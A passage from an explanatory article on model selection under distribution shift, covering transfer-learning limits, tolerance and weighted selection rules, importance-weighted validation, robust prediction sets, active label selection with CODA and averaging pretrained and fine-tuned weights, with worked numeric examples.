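*Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh, 2023) studies how a developer can choose among nested model classes, such as neural networks of increasing width, using $n_P$ labeled training examples and $n_Q$ labeled target examples, where $n_Q$ may be zero. How informative the training data are about the target depends on the class, and two numbers describe this *transfer distance* for each class $i$.

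The first, $e_i$, is the excess target error of the classifier that does best on the training distribution. The second, the *transfer exponent* $\rho_i$, describes how quickly target error falls as a classifier approaches that best one. If $\rho_i = 1$, errors on the two distributions shrink in proportion. If $\rho_i = 2$, a classifier within 1 percentage point of the training-best classifier on the training distribution may still be 10 points worse than it on the target.

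For class $i$, the excess target error that a developer can guarantee is, apart from constants and logarithms,

$$\phi(i) = \min\left\{\left(\frac{d_i}{n_P}\right)^{1/(2\rho_i)} + e_i,\ \ \left(\frac{d^*}{n_Q}\right)^{1/2}\right\}$$

where $d_i$ is the VC dimension of the class and $d^*$ is the VC dimension of the smallest class that contains the best target classifier. The first term relies on training data and the second on target data.

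A developer who knows how the classes rank by $\phi$ can choose the class with the lowest value. Hanneke and colleagues prove that without this knowledge, no procedure can guarantee a result better than the $\phi$ of the smallest class that contains the best classifier for the *training* distribution, unless the classes have some further structure. This holds even for a procedure that may return a classifier from outside all the classes.

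The difference can be arbitrarily large. Suppose there are no target labels and two classes have about the same VC dimension, with 10,000 training examples for each unit of it. Let $e_i$ be zero for both. If the smaller class has a transfer exponent of 1, its excess error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.01. If the larger class has an exponent of 4 and contains the training-best classifier, its guarantee is about 0.32. Knowing which class transfers better would reduce the guaranteed excess error from about 32 points to 1. Halving the guarantee takes 4 times as much training data for the smaller class and 256 times as much for the larger one.

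The class that transfers best can also depend on the amount of data. Hanneke and colleagues construct distributions for which widening a two-layer network lowers $e_i$ but raises $\rho_i$. The wider network has the better guarantee when training data are plentiful, but a narrower one may when they are scarce.

These results explain why information about the target is valuable, but they don't favor robust validation over ordinary validation. The procedure that reaches the best possible guarantee without knowing the transfer distances relies on selection under the training distribution, and uses target data instead when those give a better guarantee. A worst-case score computed from training data alone can't provide the distances, so the developer has to know something about the shift or obtain labeled target examples, which reduce the second term in the formula.

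### Why the theorems don't give the size of the loss

The domain adaptation results concern error on the target distribution, and the learning-theory no-free-lunch theorem concerns what a learner can guarantee before it sees any data. Neither determines how much the in-distribution accuracy of two trained models differs, so neither gives the accuracy lost by selecting for robustness. Under Wolpert's uniform average, the expected drop in accuracy would be close to zero, but only because nearly every model would have an error close to 1/2.

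In the opening example, adding a third model to A and B could remove the loss or increase it, and these theorems would hold in every case. A developer can measure the loss without assuming anything about the target by comparing the two winners on in-distribution data not used in the selection.

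## Selection rules that limit the cost

A developer can measure in-distribution accuracy before deployment, so a selection rule can limit how much of it is lost. The invented pool below adds three models to A and B from the opening example, and the minority is still 10% of the data.

| | Error on majority | Error on minority | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3% | 30% | 5.7% | 30% |
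| Model J | 4% | 25% | 6.1% | 25% |
| Model B | 6% | 12% | 6.6% | 12% |
| Model K | 7% | 14% | 7.7% | 14% |
| Model L | 10% | 10% | 10.0% | 10% |

Ordinary validation selects A, and robust validation selects L, whose in-distribution accuracy is 4.3 points lower. B's in-distribution accuracy is only 0.9 points lower than A's, and its worst-group error is only 2 points higher than L's.

### Dropping dominated candidates and setting a tolerance

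The developer can discard K first, because B has a lower error in both groups and so beats K on every mixture of them. This assumes only that the scores are accurate and that the target distribution is some mixture of the two groups. Comparing just the average and worst-group errors is less safe, because a model can beat A on both measures and still do worse on the majority group.

A *tolerance rule* keeps every candidate whose average error is within a set tolerance $\tau$ of the lowest, then selects the one with the best worst-case score. In this pool, the rule selects J at a tolerance of 0.5 points and B at 1 point, but doesn't select L until the tolerance reaches 4.3 points.

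With exact scores, the drop in average accuracy can't exceed $\tau$. If every measured average is within $e$ of the true one, the drop is at most $\tau + 2e$. The error $e$ is usually small because the average uses the whole validation set.

The tolerance limits the loss if the worst-case score is a poor guide, but it doesn't make the score more reliable. Zaveri's rule, which shortlisted models by their rank in ordinary validation, brought no clear gain on new datasets. Shortlisting by rank doesn't limit how many points are lost, and it can exclude good candidates. In *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026), which compares models that classify images from swallowable cameras, one model ranked eighth on the original dataset but second on an outside one, so a shortlist of five would have excluded it.

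### Mixing average and worst-case loss

A *weighted rule* selects the candidate with the lowest value of

$$(1-w)\,R_P(f) + w\,W(f)$$

where $R_P$ is the average risk, $W$ is the worst-case risk and $w$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the target will be either the original mixture or the minority alone, and the second case has probability $q$. The expected errors, in percent, are

$$\text{A: } 5.7(1-q) + 30q = 5.7 + 24.3q, \qquad \text{B: } 6.6(1-q) + 12q = 6.6 + 5.4q$$

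The two are equal when $18.9q = 0.9$, so B is better once $q$ exceeds about 4.8%. At that probability, the expected minority share of the target is one seventh, which matches the earlier break-even share.

Across the whole pool, the rule selects A for weights below 4.8%, B from 4.8% to about 63%, and L above that. No other candidate dominates J, but the rule never selects it because at every weight, A or B scores lower. J is therefore useful only to someone with a firm limit on the loss of in-distribution accuracy, such as a contractual guarantee that average error will be at most 6.2%.

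The weight $w$ can be read as a probability here because the minority is a worst group for every candidate. If two models have different worst groups, their worst cases are different targets, and $w$ isn't the probability of either one. The developer should then list the plausible targets and give each a probability.

The results of mixing average and worst-case loss also depend on how the worst case is defined. Protecting the hardest individual comments did little for the worst group when Chen and colleagues trained a version of their CivilComments classifier on a mix of the average loss and a smoothed maximum over single examples. It reached 89.9% average accuracy but only 18.5% on the worst group, even though they chose the mixing weight by worst-group validation. Their LV-Group method, which also protects named groups, did far better on the worst group.

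Other compromises use a less strict score than the worst case. *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (2023) considers selecting by the accuracy of the group at the tenth percentile, which allows even worse results for the few groups below it. When the developer knows a model's accuracy only within bounds, *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (2023) suggests selecting by the lower bound or by the average of the two bounds. A model with accuracy between 70% and 90% ranks above one between 76% and 80% by the average, but below it by the lower bound.

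### Penalizing differences between domains

A developer with data from several domains could also prefer models that process them all in a similar way. Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, select the model with the lowest value of

$$0.8 \times \text{classification loss} + 0.2 \times \text{domain discrepancy}$$

The discrepancy measures how much the distribution of a model's internal features differs between training domains. The formula is applied only to candidates whose validation loss falls between the 5th and 50th percentiles. The upper cutoff matters because a model that ignores its input has identical features in every domain, and therefore no discrepancy.

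They prove a result about the lowest discrepancy between known and unseen domains that a model can have without exceeding a given classification loss. As the permitted loss grows, this minimum follows a convex curve that never rises. A flat line also fits that description, so the theorem is consistent with a trade-off but doesn't show that a particular dataset has one.

Lyu and colleagues compared their criterion with ordinary validation on 12 training algorithms. The accuracies below are averages across the algorithms on domains not used in training.

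| Dataset | Algorithms with higher accuracy under the new criterion | Ordinary validation | New criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 of 12 | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| VLCS | 8 of 12 | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 9 of 12 | 10.2% | 11.4% |

On PACS, the criterion improved accuracy more often than it reduced it, but average accuracy fell because three of the reductions were between 2.6 and 4.4 points. On Colored MNIST, a two-class task in which the link between color and label reverses, both rules selected models that did far worse than guessing. The criterion assumes that features stable across the known domains will also be stable in the next one. Lyu and colleagues chose the weight of 0.2 by judgment and left open how to set it for a new dataset.

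### Choosing the size of the ambiguity set

Any rule with a worst-case term needs an ambiguity set, whose size must be chosen by a criterion other than the worst-case score. Enlarging the set never lowers a model's worst-case risk, so choosing the size by that score would always favor the smallest set.

*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the ordinary performance lost to robustness to an insurance premium. It tunes the radius for robust training by leave-one-domain-out validation. The same method can be used to choose among models that are already trained, provided that none of them trained on the held-out domain. For each radius, the developer finds the model with the best worst-case performance on the other domains, then measures it on the held-out one. Usually only a few radii need comparing, because the selected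 model changes only a few times as the radius grows. Between the uneven and even models, for example, it changes only once.

Duan and colleagues tested robust training for predicting hospital deaths in four regions of the United States, using each region in turn as the target. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk score than a random patient who survived. ERM averaged 0.852, group DRO 0.868 and their own DRO method 0.914. These figures compare training methods, so they don't show whether the tuning found a good size.

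Holding out domains can reveal only shifts that resemble differences between the known domains. In a second task, Duan and colleagues predicted which customers would stop buying from an online shop. They trained on customers who joined before the shop's first "buy one, get two free" promotion and targeted customers who joined afterward. Large email discounts were associated with customer loss in the earlier group but with retention in the later one, and no split of the earlier data contained that reversal. Their DRO method still raised the average AUROC from 0.659 to 0.689, but they warn that it can deteriorate like ERM when the real shift exceeds the range in the training domains.

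Developers without domain labels can create an artificial shift between training and validation data. *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection Under Domain Shift* uses clustering to split the data into training and validation sets that differ as much as possible. *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (2025) adds random noise to the validation examples, scores each candidate model on several noisy copies, and combines the scores. The clustering method assumes the future shift will resemble the largest difference already in the data, and the noise method assumes the developer knows what kind of noise to expect.

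### Larger prediction sets instead of lower accuracy

A developer can also keep the model chosen by ordinary selection and make its output more cautious. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) replaces a finished model's single answer with a *prediction set*, a list of labels (or a range of numbers) intended to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The method applies to one model at a time and does not choose between candidates.

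The standard method gives each validation example a score that is high when the model gives the true label a low probability. It then sets the threshold at the score that 95% of the examples fall at or below. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label that scores no higher than the threshold. This works if the new data come from the same distribution as the validation data.

The robust version uses the highest threshold that any distribution in an f-divergence ball would require. Cauchois and colleagues prove that this is just an ordinary threshold at a stricter level. For the chi-square divergence with $f(t) = (t-1)^2/2$, the level $\beta$ solves

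$$\beta - \sqrt{2\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)} = 0.95$$

For $\rho$ = 0.01, $\beta$ is about 97.3%, so with 1,000 validation examples the threshold moves from about the 950th-lowest score to the 973rd. For $\rho$ = 0.5, it moves to about the 998th, where it depends on the few most unusual examples.

They estimate the radius from variation within the validation data, on the reasoning that future data could shift at least as much as the present data already vary:

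1. Choose many random directions in the space of inputs.
2. Along each direction, find the band of inputs where the prediction sets miss the true label most often. The band must contain at least a minimum share of the data, such as a third.
3. Raise the threshold until coverage in the worst band reaches 95% for most directions, and convert that threshold into a radius.

A faster version uses regression to find one direction along which the scores rise. Cauchois and colleagues describe their method for estimating the shift as heuristic.

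Tests of the robust prediction sets used new versions of well-known image datasets, which other researchers had collected by following the original procedures. On the new CIFAR-10 images, standard prediction sets meant to have 95% coverage contained the right label 88% of the time. On the new ImageNet images, standard sets meant to have 90% coverage reached 80%. The robust sets had higher coverage than the standard sets on all the datasets and weren't much larger.

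The model's top answer, and therefore its in-distribution accuracy, stays the same. The output is less useful, however, because a doctor may not be able to act on a list of three diagnoses. Standard intervals can also fail badly when the target lies outside the training range. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* tested 11 methods that always return an interval, with a goal of 95% coverage. Under its most severe shifts, their average coverage was between 40% and 75%.

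### Reweighting validation data toward a known target

Some information about the target can make a worst-case rule unnecessary. Suppose a developer has 1,000 validation examples, 10% of them from the minority, and learns that the minority will make up 50% of the target. *Importance-weighted validation* weights each example by its group's share of the target divided by that group's share of the validation set.

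| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Validation examples | 900 | 100 |
| Weight per example | 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 |
| Mistakes by model A | 27 | 30 |
| Mistakes by model B | 54 | 12 |

A's weighted mistakes come to 15 + 150 = 165, an estimated target error of 16.5%. B's come to 30 + 60 = 90, or 9%. B makes more mistakes than A in the raw data, 66 against 57, but far fewer after weighting. If the developer had learned that the minority share would be 12%, the same calculation would have favored A, with an error of 6.2% against 6.7%, so knowing the share can also prevent unnecessary caution.

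Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because 100 examples now determine half of it. The *effective sample size* is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{900\times 0.56^2 + 100\times 5^2} \approx 360$$

so the weighted data are roughly as informative as 360 examples from the target. This is slightly optimistic for A, whose mistakes are mostly in the heavily weighted group. Its standard error is about 2.3 points, compared with 2.0 for 360 fresh examples. The 7.5-point gap between the models is still more than twice its standard error, even if they make their mistakes independently.

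This calculation uses only the target's group shares, so it requires no target labels. If the data isn't divided into groups, the developer can train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from unlabeled target inputs and convert its probabilities into weights.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this kind of evaluation and runs simulations that deliberately break them. Weighting fails in three main situations:

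- **Missing inputs.** If the target contains a third group that never appears in validation, no weight can represent it.
- **Changed labels.** If the right answer for the same input changes, weighting the old labels gives the wrong error rate.
- **Very large weights.** If only 10 of the 1,000 examples came from the minority, each would need a weight of 50 and the effective sample size would fall to about 40.

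Better estimates of the weights don't solve the last problem. The engineering benchmark also included a method that uses weights to set prediction intervals and declines to answer when the data can't support a finite interval. Under the most severe shifts, it declined 85% of the time on average, and it declined as often with exact weights as with estimated ones.

### Using a few target labels

Labels from the target avoid the first two failures, because the developer can measure target error directly. *CARVE* (2026), a paper on chip design, keeps a default model unless a rival is better by more than the margin of error when both run on the same target examples. A developer could make the ordinary winner the default. For two models and 1,000 labeled examples, Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution, gives a margin of 7.7 points at 95% confidence. At a 50% minority share, B's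 true advantage is 7.5 points, so B could easily fail that test. The normal approximation gives a much smaller margin of about 2.4 points, even if the models' mistakes are independent.

The target examples must also come from the place where the model will be used. In *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, model rankings on the two outside datasets were only weakly related, so good results at one new hospital may not predict good results at another.

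Choosing carefully which examples to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If all the candidates give the same answer for an example, its label can't help decide between them. The CODA method, from *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025), uses this fact. It first treats the candidates' combined prediction for each unlabeled target example as a provisional label, which gives a rough estimate of the mistakes each model makes on each class. From these estimates, it calculates the probability that each model is the best. A person then labels the example expected to most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, and CODA updates its estimates and repeats the process.

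Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 selection tasks with more than 3,500 models. It found a model within 1 percentage point of the best using fewer than 25 labels on over half of the tasks, and fewer than 100 labels on over 80% of them. They report that it reduced labeling by more than 70% compared with the previous best method. It had the lowest total selection regret over the first 100 labels on 18 of the 26 tasks.

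CODA failed badly on some of the other tasks. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, it had about six times the regret of labeling randomly chosen examples, and on CivilComments it had 2.3 times as much. Kay and colleagues trace both failures to unbalanced classes and biased models. The most accurate model on CivilComments correctly classified 98% of the common class but only 54% of the rare one, and CODA initially assumed that the classes were more balanced than they were. CODA also selects for average accuracy on the target, so a developer worried about the worst group would have to change CODA's selection criterion.

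### Averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights

The rules so far choose among the models at hand, but it is sometimes possible to add better ones at almost no cost. Large pretrained models can often do a task reasonably well before any training on it. Fine-tuning, which continues training on data for that task, raises in-distribution accuracy but can make the model less accurate after a shift. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, average the two sets of weights:

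$$\theta_t = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}} + t\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

Each averaging weight $t$ between 0 and 1 gives a new candidate without further training. Wortsman and colleagues tested averaging on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. It improved accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods and raised accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points. CLIP is several years old, so the gains may differ for newer models.

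Averaging the weights of two models can produce a model with lower error than either. If predictions are linear in the weights, averaging the weights equally also averages the predictions. The averaged model's squared error is then the mean of the two models' squared errors minus a quarter of the mean squared difference between their predictions. In this invented example, the mean squared difference is 0.16 in distribution and 0.24 on the target.

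| | In-distribution squared error | Target squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Equal average | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The average does better on both because the two models make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel. Neural networks aren't linear in their weights, so this is only an approximation, and it works best when fine-tuning has not moved the weights far. The developer has to score every averaged model like any other candidate.

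If the pool contained only the pretrained and fine-tuned models, choosing the more robust one would raise the in-distribution error by 0.04. Adding their average to the pool avoids this increase. Even when no single average wins on both measures, trying many values of $t$ gives closely spaced candidates, so the developer can choose a slightly more robust model, and the first gains in robustness tend to add the least in-distribution error. Averaging requires a fine-tuned model that started from the pretrained one. Averaging two networks trained separately from scratch usually produces a useless model, because the same position can have a completely different function in each network.
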